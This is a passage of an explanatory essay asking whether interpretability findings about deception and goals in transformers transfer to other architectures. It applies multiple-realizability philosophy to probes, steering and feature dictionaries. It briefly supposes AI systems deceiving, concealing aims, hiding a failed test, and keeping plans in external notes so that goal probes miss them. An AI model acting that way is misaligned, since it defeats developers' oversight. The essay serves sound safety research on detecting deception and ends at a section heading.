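# Do Interpretability Findings About Goals Transfer Across Neural Network Architectures?

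## What it means for a finding about goals to transfer

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of its processing and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Much of the motivation is safety. A language model that pursued an aim its developers never intended, and concealed it, might pass every behavioural test, but researchers hope they could still detect the aim inside the network. Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. Whether a finding about goals or deception would hold in a network built differently is mostly an empirical question, but people use "hold" in several senses, some much easier to satisfy than others.

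### A probe for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, provide a simple example of the methods at issue. They took multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge and had language models write arguments, some for the right answer and some for a wrong one. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Boxo and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position of each argument and trained a classifier to tell the deceptive arguments from the honest ones. Such a classifier is a probe. It computes

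p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the model itself alone.

The weights w define a direction, a vector in the space of activations. The further a set of activations lies along it, the more confidently the probe labels the argument deceptive. Researchers often look for features in the form of such directions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's processing, that the activations represent. Definitions vary in strictness. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units of representation that cannot be broken into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. A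 probe alone cannot show that this requirement is met. It shows that information is available in the activations, but the network may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies deception, such as a strained style in arguments for wrong answers.

Steering tests whether a direction v in a model's activations has a causal effect on its behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of v to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, and see whether the behaviour changes. They often compute v by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. If adding a supposed deception direction makes a model's answers less honest, and removing it makes them more honest, the direction has some causal effect on honesty.

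Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to choose a property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It approximates the activations h as a weighted sum of features from a learned dictionary, h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, with most of the coefficients at zero. A researcher can then search the dictionary for features that are active on deceptive answers. The dictionary has more features than h has dimensions because networks appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions.

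All of these describe what a network represents, whereas a circuit describes how it computes. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A deception circuit, if one existed, might include components that retrieve the true answer, others that detect a reason to withhold it, and others that select a false statement.

### How architectures move information

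Boxo and colleagues used six models, all transformers. In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads carry information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons transform it within a position. A probe can read the residual stream at any layer, and a steering vector is added to it just as a layer's output is.

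A recurrent or state-space network, such as Mamba or RWKV, processes text in order and updates a hidden state with each token. That state has to hold any earlier information the network will use later. Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, apply small filters to neighbouring patches and pool the results, so information spreads from local regions to the whole image over successive layers. A diffusion language model starts with masked or noisy text and fills in many positions at a time over repeated passes. It may still contain a transformer, which runs again on each pass.

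These differences affect even the simplest instruction for repeating an experiment. "The last position, two-thirds of the way up the layers" identifies a specific place in any transformer. In Mamba, the researcher must also decide whether to read a layer's output or its hidden state, and in a diffusion model, the researcher must also choose which pass to read. Barez and colleagues point out that many current studies use the predicted next token (a word or fragment of a word) to judge what a model is doing. A diffusion model does not produce its text one token after another, so its behaviour has to be measured differently.

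### "Goal" and "deception" as functional terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving, which is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This applies to anything that can have beliefs, whatever it is made of. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) formalises the definition for AI agents. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. For example, a weak player who bluffs so that a stronger one will not attack meets all three conditions. Each condition refers only to behaviour, not to any part of a network.

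A speaker can meet the last condition without believing that the claim is false. For example, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe might persuade a friend that it is. Some philosophers count this as deception. Interpretability researchers usually need a stricter definition, in which the system causes a false belief in someone else while representing the truth, because otherwise there may be no hidden knowledge for a probe to detect.

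A goal, in the functional sense, is a state that guides choice towards an outcome across changing circumstances. Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug that makes a test fail. If it finds the file locked, looks for another way to make the test pass, and stops once the test passes, then passing the test is a good candidate for its goal. Until the file was locked, an agent with only a fixed habit of editing that file would have behaved the same way.

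Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take this view explicitly in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. They use this to distinguish strategic deception from trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice misleads her, but it is probably executing a learned response rather than trying to make her believe anything. Telling the two apart requires counterfactual tests, in which researchers change what the model has reason to think and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The running example is weak evidence of strategic deception by this standard, because the models argued for wrong answers when the prompt told them to. Boxo and colleagues concede that this may not capture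 true deception.

The functional view also allows for different internal mechanisms. Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves that unmask a threat from another piece. The program may do so only because its search keeps turning them up, even though it has no "discovered attack" feature. A network could in principle deceive in the same way, without explicitly representing deception. If two networks deceive and only one has such a representation, a probe that works on the first will not find a counterpart in the second. This is one form of what philosophers call multiple realizability, the thesis that different underlying structures can implement the same psychological kind.

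### What could be the same in two networks

David Marr, a vision scientist, proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. At the level of computation, the register performs addition. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists the rules that define addition, such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the items does not affect the total. At the level of algorithm, the register represents numbers in some notation and follows a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. At the level of implementation, the register consists of wires and transistors, or gears in an older machine. Two registers can therefore compute the same totals with different algorithms, one in decimal and the other in binary, and a child with a pencil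 can follow the same algorithm as a register.

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to deception. At the computational level, they ask what function deceptive behaviour serves and what determines whether a model will lie. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an output. At the implementation level, they ask which layers, units or attention heads carry out these steps. They observe that most interpretability research has focused on implementation, the level that a new architecture changes most.

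*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. The probe's direction is an example. It describes how a model represents something, which belongs to the algorithm, but it can be written down only in the coordinates of one particular network's activations.

With that caution, "the finding transfers" can make any of four claims:

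1. Unchanged transfer: the same location or vector works in the second network as it stands.
2. Mapped transfer: a direction works in the second network after researchers fit a map between the two networks' activations.
3. Same algorithm: both networks carry out the same steps, using different parts.
4. Same procedure: the method that produced the finding in the first network succeeds when researchers run it afresh on the second.

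The list runs roughly from the most that could transfer to the least, and readers can use it to compare results that otherwise sound alike.

Transferring a vector unchanged is a demanding test. Adding one network's vector to another's activations requires the two to have the same length, and even then their coordinates may not line up, because two transformers could hold the same features with their axes rotated relative to each other. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that tried this across architectures, applying a refusal steering vector from LLaDA, a diffusion language model, directly to Llama 3, a transformer that writes one token at a time. Success would be striking, but failure would be only weak evidence against a shared feature, because Llama 3 might have the same feature in other coordinates.

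A fitted map deals with the coordinates. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran pairs of models on the same unlabelled prompts and used a penalised linear regression to predict the second model's activations from the first's. They then sent a direction through the map and compared its effect with that of the second model's own direction:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

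where E₀ is the result with no intervention. A recovery of 100% means that the imported direction works as well as the native one. For steering models towards refusal, recovery averaged 54% when the map came from ordinary questions and 102% once the prompts included harmful and harmless instructions. So a claim of mapped transfer is incomplete without the data behind the map.

Probes and steering vectors also need maps in opposite directions to transfer between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covers LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, uses a map M from model B's activations to model A's to transfer a probe w from A to B. Since w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h, applying Mᵀw to B's activations h is the same as translating them into A's space and applying w there. A steering vector is added to B's activations, so it needs a map from A to B. Either transfer can therefore work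 when the other fails.

Neither kind of success establishes a shared algorithm. Two networks might both represent that a statement is false, in ways a linear map can match, but use that information differently. Evidence for a shared algorithm would come from altering the supposed record of the true answer in each network and finding that both networks' outputs change as the algorithm predicts. Two networks could also follow the same steps with representations that no linear map connects, so the four claims are only roughly ordered.

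The fourth claim is more about the researcher's method than about the network. A researcher may successfully train a new deception probe on a new model, with new labelled answers, without learning whether the old probe would have worked there. Comparing the two results also requires a criterion for when they count as the same, and that criterion can be lenient. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matches features from separate sparse autoencoders, one for Mamba with 12,288 features and one for the transformer Pythia with 32,768. The paper acknowledges that the larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more possible matches, which may inflate the match rate.

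### Which networks, and how different

What changed between the two networks also matters. The smallest change is a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data but not the design. The next is a change in size. Changing the model family, for example from Llama to Qwen, means switching to another developer's models, usually with different training data and a different training recipe, though the two families may share an architecture. Changing the architecture, for example from a transformer to Mamba, replaces the design of the computation itself. The universality hypothesis, that networks trained on similar tasks develop the same features and circuits, could be true for some of these changes but not others.

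Published descriptions often blur the last two. Many results labeled "cross-architecture" compare families of transformers or variants of the transformer design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for instance, compares transformers with multi-head attention, where every head has its own keys and values (the vectors that determine what a head attends to and what it copies), and transformers with grouped-query attention, where several heads share them. This difference may well matter, and the paper argues that some findings will not transfer from one variant to the other. But both variants have attention heads, so comparing them cannot show whether a finding would hold in a model without them. The 11 models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues come from five families and range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but all of them are transformers.

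Transfer matters in practice because developers need to know whether a safety check validated on one system can help them assess the next. A developer might have a trusted deception probe for its current model and be close to replacing that model with one that has a new architecture. If the probe transferred unchanged, the developer could keep using it. If it transferred through a mapping between the models, the developer would need to run both on shared prompts, including some from situations where deception might arise. The developer could carry the probe over without labelled answers from the new model, but would need them to check its accuracy. If the models shared only an algorithm, the developer would know what to look for but not where. If only the procedure for building the probe carried over, the developer would need a new set of answers confidently labelled honest or deceptive for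 each new system, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have such answers even for existing models.

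## The argument from multiple realizability against transfer

If two networks can deceive by different internal means, a finding about how one does it may not hold for the other. Philosophers have debated this kind of inference since the 1960s, mostly about brains, and their conclusions vary widely in strength. If the strongest is right, studying transformers gives no reason to expect anything in particular of a network with a different architecture.

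### Pain in mammals and octopuses

In the 1950s, several philosophers proposed that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, much as water is identical to H₂O. Hilary Putnam argued against this view in *The nature of mental states* (1967), proposing instead that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". Injury causes this state, which in turn causes distress, a desire for relief and attempts to protect the injured part. On his account, any creature with an internal state that plays this role is in pain, whatever its body is made of.

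Putnam's main evidence was the variety of animals that seem to feel pain. A brain-state theorist has to find a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. But these animals have very different brains, and unrelated species that face similar problems often develop similar abilities by different physical means. The brain-state theory also covered every mental state, so a single psychological state with different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses would be enough to refute it, as Putnam points out in a passage quoted in *Putnam on identity theory*.

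The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can have distinct physical realizers, meaning distinct structures that implement them. The second is that a kind that can have distinct realizers cannot be identical to any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The first premise requires only that different realizers be possible, so a silicon robot that could feel pain would count even if nobody ever built one.

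Putnam's original argument concerned minds made of different materials, but Llama and Mamba run on the same kinds of chips and differ in the computation they perform. By 1988, Putnam had extended the argument to computational differences, holding that two systems could share a mental state without being in the same computational state. He meant this as an objection to functionalism, the theory he had once used multiple realizability to support. This later version matters more for interpretability because findings from probes and circuits are about computation.

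### Fodor on the special sciences

In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) generalized Putnam's point to the special sciences, meaning every science except basic physics. He first sets out what it would take to reduce one of them to physics. Suppose a law of economics or psychology has the form S₁ → S₂, where events of one kind bring about events of another. Reducing it requires physical kinds P₁ and P₂ that match S₁ and S₂ as a matter of natural law, and a physical law P₁ → P₂ that connects them.

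Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. It is a generalization about monetary exchanges. Some people pay with strings of wampum, others hand over dollar bills, and others sign cheques. A physical description that covered every exchange would have to be a long list of alternatives:

S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ.

Fodor calls such a description "wildly disjunctive". Each item on the list might be a genuine physical kind, but he doubts that any law of physics applies to the list as a whole. If monetary exchange did match a single physical kind, that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

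Fodor still thought economics was possible, because payments have something in common that only economics describes, even though each one is a physical event with a physical explanation. He thought psychology probably stood in the same relation to neurology. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later illustrated this with an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A description of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles would link one way of learning the number to one way of noticing the crash and one sequence of finger movements, but it would leave out what all such cases share.

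On Fodor's view, a psychology of deceptive AI could cover every architecture. If researchers established that models deceive more often when they have reason to think nobody will check, they could expect this to hold for Mamba as well as for Llama, provided both models deceive in the functional sense. Interpretability findings might not carry over, because they concern the realizers. But Fodor also expected the generalizations of special sciences to have exceptions, and expected that scientists would have to look to the lower level to explain them. This is a problem for safety, because a developer who relied on behavioural generalizations alone would have no way to predict the exceptions.

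### Kim's jade argument

Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realizability for the sake of argument and drew a harsher conclusion from it. His central example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite.

A law must be projectible, meaning that each positive instance gives some reason to expect the next instance to be the same. "Jade is green" seems to be a law, since people have seen millions of green samples and it seems right to say that if something were jade, it would be green. But jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Suppose every sample turns out to have been jadeite. The samples are still positive instances of "Jade is green", yet they give no reason to expect the next piece of nephrite to be green. The supposed law combines the claim that jadeite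 is green, for which the samples are excellent evidence, with the claim that nephrite is green, for which there is no evidence.

Kim traces the problem to the "or" in "jadeite or nephrite". If evidence that all Fs are G also confirmed that everything that is F or H is G, it would confirm that all Hs are G, for any H. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical version. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis took ibuprofen and it helped them all. Each of them has "arthritis or lupus", but it would be absurd to conclude that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.

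An obvious objection is that this argument would also rule out good inductions. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet finding that African emeralds are green gives us reason to expect that the others are green too. Kim replies that grouping things with "or" is harmless when the two groups are alike in the relevant ways. African and non-African emeralds are the same kind of mineral, but jadeite and nephrite are different minerals with different structures, and a mineral's structure explains most of its other properties.

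He then applies the argument to pain. Suppose that one neural state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles, and a third in Martians. Suppose also that psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Most functionalists agree with Kim that psychological regularities hold because of regularities in whatever realizes them. The human regularity holds because of how human brains are wired, and Martians are wired differently, so the human evidence does not support the same claim about Martians. Kim also argues against Fodor that if being in pain is equivalent, as a matter of natural law, to being in one of the three realizing states, and that list is too mixed to be a scientific kind, then pain must be too mixed as well.

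What survives is a set of local sciences. For each type of structure T there can be a law of the form

in systems with structure T: M ↔ P,

which means that such a system has the mental state M exactly when it has the physical state P. Each T has its own P. There would be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general.

Deception fits this pattern closely. If researchers studied a thousand deceptive transformers and found that a probe could read the true answer from the middle layers of every one, each would be a positive instance of the claim that deceptive networks represent the truth where a probe can find it. But if deception has different realizers in transformers and state-space models, the thousand transformers are like samples of jadeite, and the first deceptive state-space model is like a piece of nephrite. Block explains Kim's position with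 a similar term, "dormitive", which applies to any substance that puts people to sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both do so, in different ways. If a laboratory found that every dormitive substance it tested caused cancer, but all of its samples were secobarbital, Kim would see no reason to suspect diazepam.

Kim's argument goes further than Fodor's because it also threatens behavioural generalizations. Even "models deceive more when nobody will check" would need separate confirmation in each type of network, and architecture may not mark the boundary between types. Kim allows that a biological species may be too broad a category, and that the realizer of a mental state might change within one individual's lifetime. In his view, neuroscience works because humans happen to be similar enough to one another. It is likewise a matter of luck whether two transformers from different developers,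 or two training runs of the same design, are similar enough. If transformers are sufficiently alike, Kim's argument is no objection to a science of deception in transformers.

### Fodor's and Block's replies

Fodor stood by his view in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), arguing that jade is a poor model for pain. Block describes the difference as one between closed and open lists. The list of jades is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, even in other possible worlds. The list of things that could realize pain is open, because there could be silicon pains even if there are none now. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on ignoring this difference.

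Block disagrees, and for the purposes of transfer he seems to be right. If it is hard to project from jadeite to nephrite, it should be harder to project across a list that nobody can complete, such as the possible architectures of neural networks. Fodor's reply also leaves a puzzle. If the realizers of pain or money really have nothing in common, it is hard to see why they should obey the same higher-level laws. Fodor put this puzzle as a question, which Loewer (2009) took as the title of *Why is there anything except physics?*

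Block's answer to Kim is that the realizers usually do have something in common, for two reasons. The first, which he calls the Disney Principle, is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that performs a complex function. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world, anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. The second reason is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design all push different systems towards similar solutions. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each time they had to use one of the few materials transparent enough to get light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it.

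Some properties should therefore project across realizers much better than others. Block's best example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding that when an animal learns a response to one stimulus, the probability that it will respond the same way to another falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Shepard found this pattern in data on pigeons judging colours and on people listening to Morse code, and showed that a good engineer would build it into almost any creature that had to learn from experience. Block would expect it even in a general-purpose artificial intelligence. By contrast, some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because the brain areas for the two lie side by side. There is little reason to expect this in a creature with a different brain layout. Block concludes that being a kind is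 a matter of degree and depends on which property someone wants to project.

In neural networks, training plays the role of selection. If tracking which statements are true helps a network predict text, training should favour it in many architectures. Nothing comparable favours storing that information in layer 20 or along one particular vector. Block's view therefore suggests that findings about what a network represents should transfer better than findings about where it represents it, but does not establish that the former do transfer. Block admits that nobody knows how tight the constraints on thinking systems are, and warns that it is easy to invent stories about what selection must favour. The claim that any capable deceiver has to keep a record of the truth could be one of those stories.

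### The argument about AI

With these pieces in place, the case against transfer can be put as follows.

1. "Deceives" and "has a goal" are functional terms, which can apply to a network whatever its internal design. (This follows from the definitions that most researchers use.)
2. Networks with different architectures could satisfy these terms by means of different internal states and computations. (A claim about possibility, which hardly anyone disputes.)
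3. Trained networks with different architectures do in fact satisfy them by different means, and the differences affect the properties that interpretability researchers report. (Empirical.)
4. Nearly all interpretability findings about deception and goals come from transformers. (Empirical, and true.)
5. Evidence about some members of a group supports a claim about the others only if the members are alike in the respects that bear on the claim. (A principle of inductive reasoning, which Kim's jade example supports.)
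6. Therefore, existing findings about deception and goals do not support claims about networks with other architectures.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise. Without that premise, it establishes only that transfer could fail, which nobody denies. People often support the premise with evidence from simulated neurons and from language models.

### Same behaviour, different parts

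The best-known biological evidence comes from *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder. They studied the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Their computer model had three cells that should fire repeatedly in a fixed order. They generated more than 20 million circuits by combining different versions of each cell with different synapse strengths. About 450,000, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm that matched recordings from real lobsters on every measure the researchers checked. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms despite very different synapses and cell properties.

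This is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer a mechanism from behaviour. A biologist who measured one synapse in one successful circuit could be badly wrong about the same synapse in the next. But the circuits all had the same three cell types and the same wiring diagram, so the study doesn't show what happens when the design changes. The researchers also chose the parameter values from a grid to find out which would work. In a living lobster, evolution and development produce the values, and they might heavily favour some regions of the grid.

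Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a related kind of flexibility in a trained language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On a factual recall task, they measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the final prediction and by how much the prediction changed when they removed the layer's output. Some layers contributed a lot directly, but removing them made little difference because later layers typically restored about 70% of the lost effect. The model developed these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

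In 1993, Terence Horgan suggested that multiple realizability "might well begin at home", within a single person's brain at a single moment (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Activations in neural networks can also vary considerably while behaviour stays the same.

Self-repair is a problem for interpretability because researchers often remove a component to see whether a network relies on it. If other layers compensate, a small effect does not show that the component was unimportant. But self-repair is weaker evidence for the third premise. The backup layers belong to the same transformer and learned from the same data, and they may compute much the same thing as the layer they replace. The compensation is incomplete, so the original layer contributed something that the others could not. To support the premise, researchers would need to find two networks that perform the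 same task by different means when both are intact.

### New architectures and goals outside the network

Some AI safety researchers have used multiple realizability to criticise interpretability as a whole. They call the environment in which a system is implemented its substrate, which includes a network's architecture and, for some purposes, the software around it. They worry about what they call substrate-flexible risk, the possibility that a dangerous behaviour persists while the substrate changes in ways that make existing safety tools useless. They attribute two assumptions to mechanistic research. The first, fixity of structure, is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to remain relevant as the systems become more capable. The second, reliability of extrapolation, is that researchers can draw dependable conclusions about a system's safety from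 facts about its structure.

The two can fail separately. A new architecture could make the first false while the second remains true of every older model. Even if the architecture stays the same, a thorough account of the network could omit a danger that arises from how people use it.

These critics give a good example of why findings about one system may not transfer to another, even if both can perform the same computation. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules, and in principle it can run any program that a laptop can. But knowing in detail how a program runs on the grid would help little in debugging the same program on a laptop.

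Architectures might change in several ways. People might invent a more efficient design, as they did when transformers replaced recurrent networks and made some older interpretability tools less useful. So far, researchers have adapted transformer tools to designs such as Mamba. AI systems might also take over the design work, without regard for whether people can understand the result, or eventually modify themselves. Automated design has already produced strange mechanisms. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some of the components it needed were not connected to the path between input and output. The circuit relied on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, which someone tracing the wiring would have missed. This is some evidence that automated search can find realizers that no engineer would think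 of, although evolving a circuit on a physical chip is very different from training a language model.

Another scenario requires no new architecture. Suppose researchers have reliable probes for goals inside a model, and a company then connects the model to a notes file, a planning program and a set of tools. The overall plan may be stored partly in the notes, while the model handles one small step at a time. Each step looks harmless, and the probes, which were developed on the model alone, detect no goal, even though the combined system still functionally has one.

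This could plausibly make a probe fail, but it is less clear that it would defeat interpretability. The model has to read the notes before it can act on them, so at least part of the goal may reappear in its activations. If the notes are in plain English, they will also be easier to inspect than any vector. The scenario is most worrying when the notes are unreadable or when each call to the model involves so little of the plan that there is nothing to detect. The critics themselves propose developing methods that can adapt as the substrate changes. Their scenarios give good reason to doubt that structure will stay fixed over the long run, but much less reason to believe that the next architecture will realize deception differently from the current one.

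### From "can" to "does"

Putnam needed only the possibility of different realizers, because a mental state that could have several cannot be identical to one of them. A prediction about transfer needs to know how often training actually produces different ones. Suppose that there are many possible mechanisms for deception, and that training a deceptive network with architecture A produces mechanism i with probability pᵢ, while training one with architecture B produces it with probability qᵢ. The probability that one network of each kind will share a mechanism is

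p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

The number of possible mechanisms does not directly affect this sum. Even if there are a million, two networks will match at least 90% of the time if both architectures produce the same mechanism 95% of the time. Suppose instead that architecture A produces that mechanism 95% of the time and architecture B only 5% of the time. Two networks with A will still match at least 90% of the time, so a finding could replicate in one transformer after another. But a network with A and one with B will match less than 10% of the time. Kim's argument is a warning about this situation, and no amount of further work on transformers would reveal it.

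The simulated lobster circuits show that many mechanisms are possible, but not how likely each one is. Fodor said that his own case rested on how the world happens to be, and called the matter "finally an empirical question". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists also think it is an empirical question whether any particular kind is multiply realized. It suggests memory as a likely example, since humans rely on the hippocampus and bees on structures called mushroom bodies, but biologists had to examine both animals to learn this. Some philosophers doubt that such cases are common. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for multiple realization is much weaker than Fodor assumed. Part of the dispute is about how finely to describe two mechanisms before comparing them.

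In Kim's jade argument, the imagined records contain no nephrite, so they give no reason to think either that nephrite is green or that it isn't. In the same way, the lack of evidence from state-space models does not make it likely that a deception probe would fail on them. Kim's argument also applies only to groups whose members differ in the relevant respects, so anyone who uses it has to show that transformers and state-space models are more like jadeite and nephrite than like African and non-African emeralds. The two designs move information between words differently, which might lead them to different mechanisms. But developers train both on similar text, to do the same job, with the same basic method of adjusting weights, and Block would expect this to produce some similarities.

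The answer may well differ between findings, so researchers would have to test each one on networks that lack attention. In the meantime, a developer who has tested a deception probe only on transformers should not be reassured by a low score from a state-space model.

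## How mechanists answer the argument

The case against transfer depends on the premise that networks with different architectures deceive by different means. That premise requires a standard for when two means count as the same, and the argument doesn't include one. Mechanists are philosophers who explain a capacity by showing which organized parts and operations produce it. They and their allies have worked for some 25 years on what that standard should be, mostly in relation to brains.

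### Coarse descriptions of minds, fine descriptions of brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realization looks common only because philosophers describe mental states at a coarser grain, or in less detail, than brain states. Philosophers count a human and an octopus as both hungry, but treat almost any anatomical difference as a difference in brain state. In a conference version of the paper, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) compare the two animals using the same grain for mind and brain. At a coarse grain, both animals are in a state that makes them look for food, and their brain states may match too. At a fine grain, they look for different foods in different ways, so they no longer share a mental state and nobody should expect them to share a brain state.

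Bechtel and Mundale draw their evidence from the way neuroscientists work. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas according to its cells and layers. He drew on 55 species of mammals and gave the same number to what he took to be the same area in each. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaques, largely to understand human vision. Brain imaging studies average results across people after fitting their brains to a common template. Bechtel and Mundale point out that if each person used different areas for the same task, the averages would show little.

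AI researchers can easily make the same mistake about grain by describing behavior broadly and mechanisms in detail. The word "deceives" covers both a chatbot that argues for a wrong answer and a coding agent that hides a failed test, but descriptions of mechanisms often name individual layers and attention heads. At that level of detail, even two training runs of the same transformer differ. A coarser description, such as "retrieves the true answer and then selects a different one", might fit both runs and perhaps a state-space model.

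Lawrence Shapiro, himself sceptical of multiple realization, makes the best objection to the evidence about brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted in 2008 that Bechtel and Mundale compare only homologous structures, which different species inherited from a common ancestor, so their similarity is unsurprising. A proper test would compare different brains that have similar abilities. This matters for AI because Mamba has no attention heads to compare with a transformer's, so researchers cannot rely on anything like common descent to match up the parts.

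Other philosophers dispute the claim that neuroscience assumes a single realizer. Carrie Figdor points out that neuroscientists have a word, "degeneracy", for cases where structurally different elements perform the same function. They need it because imaging studies often find different areas active in different people doing the same task, or in one person on different occasions. Daniel Weiskopf has compared early vision across species and argued that different physical mechanisms can converge on the same functional property.

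There is also no common scale for comparing the grain of a psychological description with that of an anatomical one. When different brain activity seems to accompany the same mental state, Bechtel and Mundale reply that the mental state is usually not described finely enough. If that reply is always available, no observation could count against their view. Their diagnosis is still a useful warning to anyone comparing two networks, but it doesn't show that the networks will match when the descriptions have the same grain.

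### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000, Shapiro asked which differences between two realizers should count. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one are both rigid enough to pull a cork, and they pull it in the same way, so Shapiro treats them as a single realizer of the function. The same goes for two corkscrews of different colours. A winged corkscrew, which raises the cork as the user pushes down two arms, is a better candidate for a different realizer, and *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts it as one.

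From this Shapiro builds a dilemma:

1. Two systems that perform the same function either differ in the properties that matter to how they perform it, or they do not.
2. If they do not, they are the same realizer, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews.
3. If they do, few laws will be true of both. The ones that remain will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.
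4. So a supposed multiply realized kind either has only one realizer or is of little use to science.

Suppose Llama and Mamba both store whether a statement is true, in coordinates that a linear map connects, and use this information in the same way when they deceive. The difference in coordinates is then like the difference between steel and aluminium. If Mamba instead deceives without storing whether the statement is true, that affects how it deceives, so Shapiro would expect few interesting generalizations to cover both networks. This counts against transfer, and is much the same as Kim's conclusion. The dilemma makes it harder to show that two networks have different realizers, but it doesn't support transfer once someone has shown that they do.

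In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned the idea into a test. They explain in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that they designed their account around what multiple realization is supposed to do, which is rule out theories that identify mental states with brain states. Two systems pass if they perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and if those differences contribute to what the systems have in common. In one experiment, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see, but they were much worse than normal ferrets at telling visual patterns apart. Polger and Shapiro therefore deny that the rewired cortex performs the same function, as a second realizer of vision would have to.

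What Ken Aizawa calls compensatory differences may be the strongest counterexample to the dilemma. In these cases, a change in one part offsets a change in another, so the overall result stays exactly the same. The simulated lobster circuits come close to this. The differences between their parts matter to how each circuit works, yet biologists can say many interesting things about the rhythm they share. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* argues that, by a slightly updated version of Polger and Shapiro's own criterion, nature contains more cases of multiple realization than they allow. *Multiple Realization in Systems Biology* (2022) points to network motifs, design principles that recur in different organisms and perform specific functions.

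The test also leaves room for judgement about which differences are relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Polger and Shapiro's 2012 criteria did not count the camera eyes of vertebrates and the compound eyes of insects as a case of multiple realization, but their 2016 test does.

### Mechanisms grouped by purpose

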